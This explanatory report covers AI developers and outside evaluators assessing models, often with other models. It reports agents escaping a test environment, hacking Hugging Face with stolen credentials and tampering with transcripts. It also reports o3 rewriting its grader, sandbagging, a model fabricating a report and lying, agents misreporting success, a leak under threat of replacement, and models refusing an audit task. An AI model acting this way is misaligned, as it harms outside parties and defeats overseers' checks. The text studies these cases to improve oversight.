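Models contribute to these assessments at several points. In an automated behavioural audit, for example, an investigator model acts out a scenario with the model under test, playing the user and anyone else it requires. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic ran about 2,600 of these sessions for Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026.

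| Task | Model that did it | Model under assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Checking training tasks for incentives to seek power | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Debugging test software and analysing results | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
| Reviewing the draft alignment section of the card | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 |
| Summarising training transcripts, to flag worrying behaviour | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| Playing the investigator in audits | Mythos Preview, and a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training | Opus 4.8 |
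| Scoring how well behaviour fits the character Anthropic intends | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |

All of these are same-model auditors. OpenAI also uses a model as a judge in its confession training.

### Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card that its staff had used the model extensively, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It warned that a misaligned model could "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", and that as models improve and deadlines stay short, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

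Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, for two reasons. It believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that the model pursues consistently across many situations. It had also found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Neither reason covers honest mistakes. Suppose the test software crashes on some transcripts, and the model fixes the problem by having the software skip them. If the model tends to misbehave in the long, messy sessions that cause crashes, its results will improve even though it was only trying to get the software to run. A busy engineer who sees that the software now works may not check which transcripts it skips.

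Test software does miss things. By early March, Anthropic had lowered three of the card's scores because a better detector had found 17 cases of cheating or unintended solutions that the original had missed. No score fell by more than a quarter of a percentage point, and nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 caused the original detector to miss those cases.

### Is the reasoning circular?

Anthropic's second reason looks circular. If Opus 4.6 were dangerous, it might have tampered with the tests, so clean results alone don't prove that it isn't dangerous.

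How much this matters depends on how likely the tampering would be to succeed. Let $m$ be the chance that untouched tests miss a dangerous model, and $t$ the chance that a dangerous model manages to fix the result. The chance that it gets a clean result is then

$$t + (1-t)\,m$$

Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, that $m$ is 10%, and that safe models always get a clean result. Without tampering, a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to 1.1%. If tampering works half the time, the risk falls only to 5.8%, and if it always works, the risk stays at 10%. So the tests can still provide some evidence, but $t$ has to be estimated from other evidence.

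The best reply to the objection is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which the company published on February 10. It makes three separate claims about Opus 4.6:

1. Models trained as Anthropic currently trains them are relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals.
2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.

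In the calculation, the first claim is about the starting risk, the second is the clean result, and the third is that $t$ and $m$ are low. Anthropic didn't consider any of them sufficient alone.

Much of the evidence for the first claim didn't depend on Opus 4.6. People had used its predecessors widely, including for important work, without seeing warning signs of such goals. Anthropic's researchers had also deliberately tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Models they had trained to lie about certain information usually admitted it when pressed. Another model, trained to have a hidden objective, disclosed it so readily that the researchers had to train it intensively to stop. These experiments mostly used older and weaker models, though.

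Some of the other evidence came from Opus 4.5, a model closely related to the one being assessed. Anthropic wanted to check whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking, so it gave Opus 4.5 the details of every task, along with the training code, and asked it to score each task from 0 to 100 for concern. No task scored above 18, excluding a small minority on which the grader failed to run. Using a related model doesn't remove the circularity, because someone then has to explain why Opus 4.5 was a reliable grader.

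The second claim rests partly on evidence that Opus 4.6 could not easily have influenced through Anthropic's test code. Staff monitored the model's behaviour in pilot use inside and outside the company, and outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute tested it too. Apollo Research, another outside tester, drew no firm conclusion about the model's alignment because the model so often recognised the tests. Anthropic also surveyed 16 employees about the model's abilities, and none thought it could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher, even with the better supporting software they expected soon. Employees have an interest in their company's product, but a bug in the test code is unlikely to have changed their opinion of a model they worked with.

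Only the third claim deals directly with tampering, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was still unreliable at complex tasks, which would make a long deception hard to sustain. But the system card reports that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors.

Anthropic's reasoning is therefore not purely circular, but most of the independent evidence concerns the model's general behavior, and very little concerns what it did to the test code. Anthropic lists monitoring of proposed code changes among its safeguards, which addresses that question more directly. Rerunning a sample of the tests on software the model had never touched would be an even more direct check, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Overall, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

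### Mythos Preview reviews the Opus 4.7 card

In April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review what its staff had written about another model, Opus 4.7, in that model's card. Mythos was the more capable model, and Anthropic had announced it nine days before the Opus 4.7 card and decided not to release it generally. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary that quotes the review, Mythos received a near-final draft of the card's alignment section and access to relevant staff discussions on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic asked it to compare the two and point out material misrepresentations or important concerns the draft had left out. The company printed the answer verbatim in the card.

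Mythos called the draft a fair summary. It confirmed that the draft disclosed the three issues that staff had discussed most: Opus 4.7's heightened evaluation awareness, the increase in deception when researchers suppressed that awareness, and worse results on some kinds of misuse. But it also made several criticisms:

- Some of the points in the opening summary were "milder" than the detailed sections, or than the language researchers had used while they were working.
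- The authors had been short of time, and would have liked longer to explain the results on evaluation awareness.
- Anthropic had less evidence from internal use than it had for some earlier models.

An outsider could have found part of the first problem by comparing the summary with the details, but only someone with access to the staff's messages could have checked the summary against what researchers said to one another. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, saw this as the method's main advantage. In remarks quoted by thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he argued that outsiders can more easily trust a company not to lie about a model's answer than trust the company's judgement on a messy question where it wants a particular result.

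However, as thezvi pointed out, Anthropic asked Mythos whether the draft matched the internal discussions, not whether the assessment was right. If the staff had overlooked a problem, they wouldn't have discussed it on Slack, and a faithful summary would have left it out too. Thezvi also doubted that the wording of the request gave Mythos full permission to express its own opinion.

Even on the narrower question, "a fair summary" is informative only if Mythos would have objected to an unfair one. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested rewriting the summary to make it unreasonable to varying degrees and seeing whether the verdict changed. The GAO used the same idea when it submitted invented products to Energy Star, but this test would be much cheaper. For instance, Anthropic could delete one of the three main concerns from the draft and see whether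 Mythos noticed.

The criticisms are better evidence than the approval, because a sycophantic reviewer would probably have left them out. But they were mild, and none gave Anthropic a reason to delay the release. Anthropic also chose the question and the documents, and could have withheld the answer.

The reviewer, Mythos, had a mixed record. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic considered Mythos its best-aligned model so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. Thezvi recounts that Mythos once made up an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing, and another time skipped an easy check and lied about it. These incidents are a reason to spot-check its review, though they don't show that the review was dishonest. Thezvi proposed letting selected outsiders question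 Mythos while it still had access to the internal discussions, with monitoring to prevent leaks.

### Agreement within a family

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 4.8 the following month. In that model's card, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier of capability beyond Mythos Preview, so the reviewer was again at least roughly as capable as the model it was assessing. This time, Mythos also pointed out that no evaluation looked for training-gaming, where a model behaves well in training only to get a good score. It also asked Anthropic to confirm that a claim about late training held for the version it was releasing. So a closely related model can notice some of what the developer's staff have missed, or at least haven't written down.

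Outside critics of the Opus 4.8 card were more worried that related models would all miss the same problems. Opus 4.7 had screened the training transcripts, helped run the audits and scored some of the results. Mythos Preview had also helped with the audits and then reviewed the draft. The critics argued that because these models share much of their training, and probably many of their assumptions, their agreement may show only that the family is consistent.

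Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but didn't think this had affected them much. It relied on a test of whether a judge rates transcripts more favourably when told that Claude wrote them. On an earlier version of this test, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, according to *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card. But the test measures favouritism towards a name, which is a form of conflict of interest, and the critics were worried about shared error. If training had taught every Claude model to treat a certain kind of overconfident claim as normal, the investigator wouldn't probe for it, the judge wouldn't mark it down under any label, and the reviewer would find the write-up accurate.

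Vermeule's advice to compare an arrangement for judges with the available alternatives also applies here. A model from another developer would probably share fewer of Claude's blind spots, but Anthropic may be unwilling to show its staff's private messages to a competitor's model. People could read some of the 2,600 audit transcripts, but reading all of them closely would be slow.

Anthropic also has a method that relies less on related models' opinions. It looks for transcripts in which internal activity associated with deception or cheating is unusually strong, groups them, and has people review the groups. For Opus 4.7, this found a few cases of reward hacking and similar behaviour, but nothing Anthropic considered unusually concerning. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* points out that the technique was new in the Mythos Preview card and a routine check nine days later, and warns that readers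 tend to question routine checks less. By November, Anthropic was also using internal activity to study Mythos 5.2's evaluation awareness.

Anthropic continued to compare new models with earlier ones when assessing their risk. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the company had rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. But in September, in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. That makes it harder to use the clean record of earlier models as evidence that a new one is safe. Such a record was some of the best independent evidence Anthropic had for Opus 4.6.

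## Outside evaluators of AI developers

Anthropic relied on the judgments of Claude models when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, so both the company and the models were engaged in self-assessment. An outside evaluator with no stake in the product removes the developer's conflict of interest, but it can still miss whatever the models miss if it uses the same ones to examine the evidence.

### Where the law accepts the developer's word

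The EU's AI Act relies heavily on self-certification. Most developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, may use a procedure called internal control. The developer checks its own design process, documentation and quality management against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies, without needing anyone else's approval. The Act does require an outside body to assess many AI systems built into products such as medical devices, and some biometric systems unless the developer has followed official technical standards. These duties have not yet taken effect.

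General-purpose models such as Claude come under separate rules. Their developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires independent assessments in some situations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law as passed doesn't require them to use any. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

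In September 2026, the US federal government still relied on a voluntary process. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that the White House preferred the industry to find ways to police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official said of the companies. Several developers have since promised more than the law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies that signed a White House accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It also reports that Anthropic has begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access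 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

### The case for outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of these incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them.

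That describes Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI could not count on keeping the attack secret, much like a worker whose employer reports his wages to the tax authority. No one detected Anthropic's incidents when they happened, and Anthropic held the records for months without noticing them. An outside evaluator would therefore have had to search those records to find the incidents.

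Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would license independent verification organisations. These would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They cite aviation and accounting as industries where companies don't have the final say. Those precedents are less reassuring than Freedman and Hadfield suggest, since Boeing's own employees approved much of the 737 MAX and Enron paid the firm that audited it.

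Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Big accounting firms once reviewed each other in a similar way, and Andersen passed its review. AI developers may compete too fiercely to be that lenient, but that competition also makes them unlikely to show each other much.

The timing of an evaluation also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the earlier work itself, but the incident supports it, since most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

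### Funding, access and personal ties

METR relies mainly on donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access. Other evaluators may find it harder to refuse such money. Tech Policy Press warns that many are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

AI developers choose their evaluators, so even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access and can be replaced next time if the developer dislikes its report. The Gujarat experiment removed this pressure by assigning auditors to factories at random.

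Some evaluators also have personal ties to developers. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are probably true, but the FAA also used the second to argue for using Boeing's engineers.

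The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people in September, calls for evaluators to have editorial control, access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation. It also says that developers should not own evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on what evaluators find. This last condition would still allow a developer to pay a fixed fee, but in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments, agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients.

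Many of the Forum's 12 member organisations are evaluators, so evaluators have helped to write the rules for their own independence. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, fails to catch recent employment at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The cooling-off rule for financial auditors at least covers some moves from auditor to client.

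Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only the risk report. A few weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used much deeper access to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic let it state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

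So deeper access may improve an evaluator's judgment while making it harder for outsiders to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing evidence lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. If most of the important evidence is unpublished, they have to trust the evaluator's judgment much as they previously had to trust the developer's.

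### Doubts about methods

Financial auditors can check a company against accounting rules. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks AI evaluators have nothing comparable. In her view, developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish what they find than certify that a company is safe.

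Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to sympathise with it, which accountants would call a familiarity threat. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise them afterwards. But he also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents. That access almost always risks familiarity.

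A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be evaluating it. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An evaluator who appears to work at one might therefore see unusually careful behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do.

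### Who does an assessment protect?

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the US civil liberties group CDT, supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A narrow audit can be worse than none if an employer uses a clean result to answer complaints about something the auditor never examined.

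Licensed verification might have a similar problem. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, which Freedman runs, promotes a model in which the government sets safety standards, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". If developers can choose among competing verifiers, and approval strengthens their position in court, the most lenient verifier may attract the most business. A government could revoke that verifier's licence, but this threat works only if someone checks the verifiers' work. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over auditors, and false reports were still common.

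### The investigation at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the resulting report. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total.

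OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The investigators had no mandate to ask how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI had already said publicly that related incidents began in May and that agents continued to compromise its systems after July 13, but both were outside the scope.

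OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could usually say where it had done so, and they reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. They made further edits in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone.

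METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. The investigators used these credits for the work itself, so METR could not keep them like a fee. METR's dependence on access probably mattered more. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission counts in their favour, since an evaluator trying to hide its closeness to a developer would have left it out. But like the agents in Moore's experiments, they may have underestimated how much they were influenced.

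#### Finding out what was missing

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators also had a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages related to Hugging Face, they could trace only 3 to the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

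OpenAI then provided a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the search found the exact action behind 93. The random check had shown that the first selection was badly incomplete, which gave the investigators a specific reason to ask for more. It worked because they could compare two sets of records, although OpenAI had supplied both.

#### Relying on a model that took part

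The larger set created a new problem, its length. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that together they were about as long as 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person reading full time would need about 40 years to finish them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the unreleased OpenAI model ran nearly all the rest. So although the investigators were outsiders, they depended on a model to audit an incident that involved copies of itself.

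METR stated three limits that resulted from this reliance.

One analysis agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these mistakes and expected that others remained. Spot checks were difficult because the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow. One search found that agents had tampered with about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small experiments, but the investigators also found cases it had missed, so the true figure is probably higher.

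GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board the agents used to coordinate. The investigators worried that such summaries had understated the agents' deception or made their teamwork look more impressive.

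GPT-5.6 Sol might have deliberately deceived the investigators in its analysis. It had knowingly taken part in forbidden activity during the incident, and reading about agents colluding might have made it more likely to collude. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

These limits matter most when an analysis agent reports that there was little to find. A person can check a claim about a particular passage by reading it, but a report of finding little is much harder to check. For example, the searches found only rare and weak signs that the agents had tried to avoid detection by people. That may be right, but an analysis agent that overlooked, excused or concealed such behaviour would have given the same answer.

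The investigators replied that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, which is hard to dispute given that three people had six days. They also thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. A larger team could have read more transcripts, and a model from another developer would at least not have taken part in the attack, though OpenAI would have had to trust a competitor's model with its confidential records.

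## Experiments on how AI models judge their own work

METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which copies of the model had taken part, and could only guess how much this had biased its summaries. Experiments can measure this kind of bias if researchers already know which work is bad. They can count how often a model approves bad work, and check whether it approves its own bad work more often than that of others.

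### When a model is right to prefer its own work

A model that rates its own answers highly may simply have given better answers. Suppose a strong model and a weak one both attempt 100 problems, and the strong model gives the better answer to 80 of them. A perfect judge would choose the strong model's answer 80 times, so if the strong model is the judge and chooses its own answer 80 times, it may not be biased. If it chooses its own answer 90 times, at least 10 of those choices are wrong.

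Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Researchers measure it by asking a model to compare different texts, so they have to account for differences in quality. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it is presented as the model's own. Differences in quality can't explain this bias, because only the presentation changes.

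The earliest of these experiments studied self-preference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured long answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to its preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, as their own text is. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favoured other models from the same family, which matters to developers who use one to grade another.

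The early experiments often didn't check whether the text a model preferred was better. Later ones used problems with known answers and looked only at cases where the judging model's own answer was wrong.

### Favouritism or ignorance?

A model that picks its own wrong answer when judging may be guessing rather than favouring its own work, because a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise the correct solution.

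Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by changing who wrote the wrong answer. The judge first chose between its own wrong answer and a better one. It then chose between that better answer and a wrong answer from a different model, so that neither option was its own. The difference measures favouritism:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{chooses its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{chooses another model's wrong answer})$$

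They repeated four earlier studies with this correction, using 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The percentage varied widely, as these examples show.

| Judge and task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
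|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, academic questions | 65% | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, academic questions | 62% | 19 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended instructions | 44% | 23 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 31% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

The last row comes from a repeat of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's work on summaries, in which GPT-4 was harder on its own inferior summaries than on another model's. Several larger models still showed a clear bias. Most of the models in the study are old and small by current standards, so it can't show how biased today's models are, but larger models tended to favour themselves more, which isn't encouraging. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce the bias, and seemed to increase it in the Qwen models.

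The method assumes that the two wrong answers are about equally convincing. If the other model's mistakes were more persuasive, the method would understate the bias. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer, and separately using only models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise.

The correction explains the judges' mistakes but doesn't reduce them. Llama-3.3-70B still chose its own wrong answer about 65% of the time on the academic questions it had failed. A developer who relied on it to grade itself would accept the same number of wrong answers whether the cause was favouritism or ignorance, but the remedies differ. Hiding who wrote each answer might reduce favouritism, while a judge that can't recognise the right answer has to be replaced by one that can.

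### The same patch in a different place

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided the problem of unequal answers by keeping the answer the same. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A conversation with such a model consists of alternating messages, or turns, from a user and the assistant, and the experiments varied where the work to be rated appeared:

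- In a fresh conversation, the work was part of the user's message, along with a request to rate it.
- In the previous-turn format, the work was the assistant's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single message.

In the main coding task, models wrote patches, or changes to existing code, to fix problems reported in real software projects. They then rated each patch's correctness out of 10, and automatic tests showed which patches actually worked. The measure of success was the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half:

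$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{working}} > r_{\text{broken}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{working}} = r_{\text{broken}})$$

Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. In the same-turn format, it put about 11 in 100 pairs of working and broken patches in the wrong order, compared with 1 in 100 in a fresh conversation. Its ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

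In a second coding task, on security, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as using unverified dependencies. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed this advice, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the model's own work.

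Risk ratings shifted most in simulated office work, where an AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. In some of the computer-use tests, models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. Khullar and colleagues excluded those cases, so the results cover only cases in which the model went along with the premise.

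Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the security of code did not consistently reduce its bias.

In the coding tasks, nobody rewarded a model for rating its patch highly, and GPT-5 could tell good patches from bad almost perfectly in a fresh conversation. The bias therefore doesn't require an incentive or an inability to judge patches. Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes it in models, but they compare it to people's habit of defending choices they have already made. The agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments similarly kept favouring their clients in private valuations.

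### Passing the test and failing at work

Developers would probably get a misleading answer about whether a model can check its own code if they tested it on a fixed set of patches, each presented as the model's earlier message. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it scored 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats, with no sign of the drop that GPT-5 showed on its own patches. The bias was strongest when a model had actually written the work, which suggests that models somehow recognise their own work.

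Suppose that a monitor approves 2% of insecure patches in a test made up of other models' work, and the developer considers that acceptable. If the monitor is five times as likely to approve insecure patches of its own, 10% will get through in real use, and the test results will give no hint of it. The test has to use patches that the monitor has just written itself. (OpenAI tested its confession training on the model's own answers, so those results already include any bias of this kind.)

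A simpler remedy is to move the work to a fresh conversation. A new copy of the model can review the work better than the copy that did it, even though their weights are identical. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse earlier computation, because the model has to process the material again. The fresh copy still misses whatever the model can't recognise, as Roytburg and colleagues' judges did.

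All of these tasks were short and simple. In a long session, a model may be more influenced by its earlier turns or lose track of what it did. The bias also isn't universal. Seven of ten models were, on average, more critical of essays they hadn't written when those essays were presented as their own.

### Telling a model who the author is

Explicitly telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in fresh conversations and attributed them to the model itself, to another model or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 across these conditions.

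This matters for the favouritism test that Anthropic cited in defence of using Claude models to judge one another, because that test also relies on telling the judge who the author is. Anthropic found that a pre-release version of Mythos Preview favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.1 points out of 10, not significantly different from zero. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test, and so did the older Haiku 4.5, especially when the instructions reminded it that it was Claude.

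The stronger Claude models hardly favour the name. But a weaker Claude model had written all the transcripts, because Anthropic didn't want graders to see their own work. The test therefore couldn't detect a bias that depends on a model recognising its own work, so a model with a low score could still have a large bias of the kind GPT-5 showed.

Anthropic's behavioural audits may avoid much of that bias because a separate judge evaluates the transcript. This is similar to the fresh conversation in which GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately.

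### How well models audit other agents

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how reliably models judge long records of what other agents did, using METR transcripts in which human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task, and Hall and Thompson didn't rewrite the instructions to persuade them because they wanted results comparable with METR's.

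A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because an auditor that flags everything will catch every offence. When the AI auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking.

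Some of those cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and changed the scoring function to give itself full marks. All the auditors caught this because they could read its written reasoning, where it explained the trick. The sandbagging was mostly artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage a task, then removed those instructions from its reasoning.

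A 5% false-alarm rate becomes a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. If an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate checked 10,000 sessions, 200 of which involved an offence, and caught 98% of the offences, it would correctly flag 196 sessions and wrongly flag 490, so more than 70% of its alarms would be false.

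Hall and Thompson concluded that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not where someone needs to catch nearly every case. The estimate is possible because known error rates can be subtracted. If an auditor catches a share $d$ of offences, wrongly flags a share $f$ of innocent sessions and flags a share $F$ of all sessions, the true rate of misbehaviour is

$$\frac{F-f}{d-f}$$

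In the example, 6.86% of sessions get flagged, and the formula correctly gives 2%. It can't identify which sessions make up that 2%, and it is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate, $f$. If the developer thinks $f$ is 6% when it is really 5%, the estimate falls to 0.9%. Developers would need people to check a random sample of sessions to get $f$ right.

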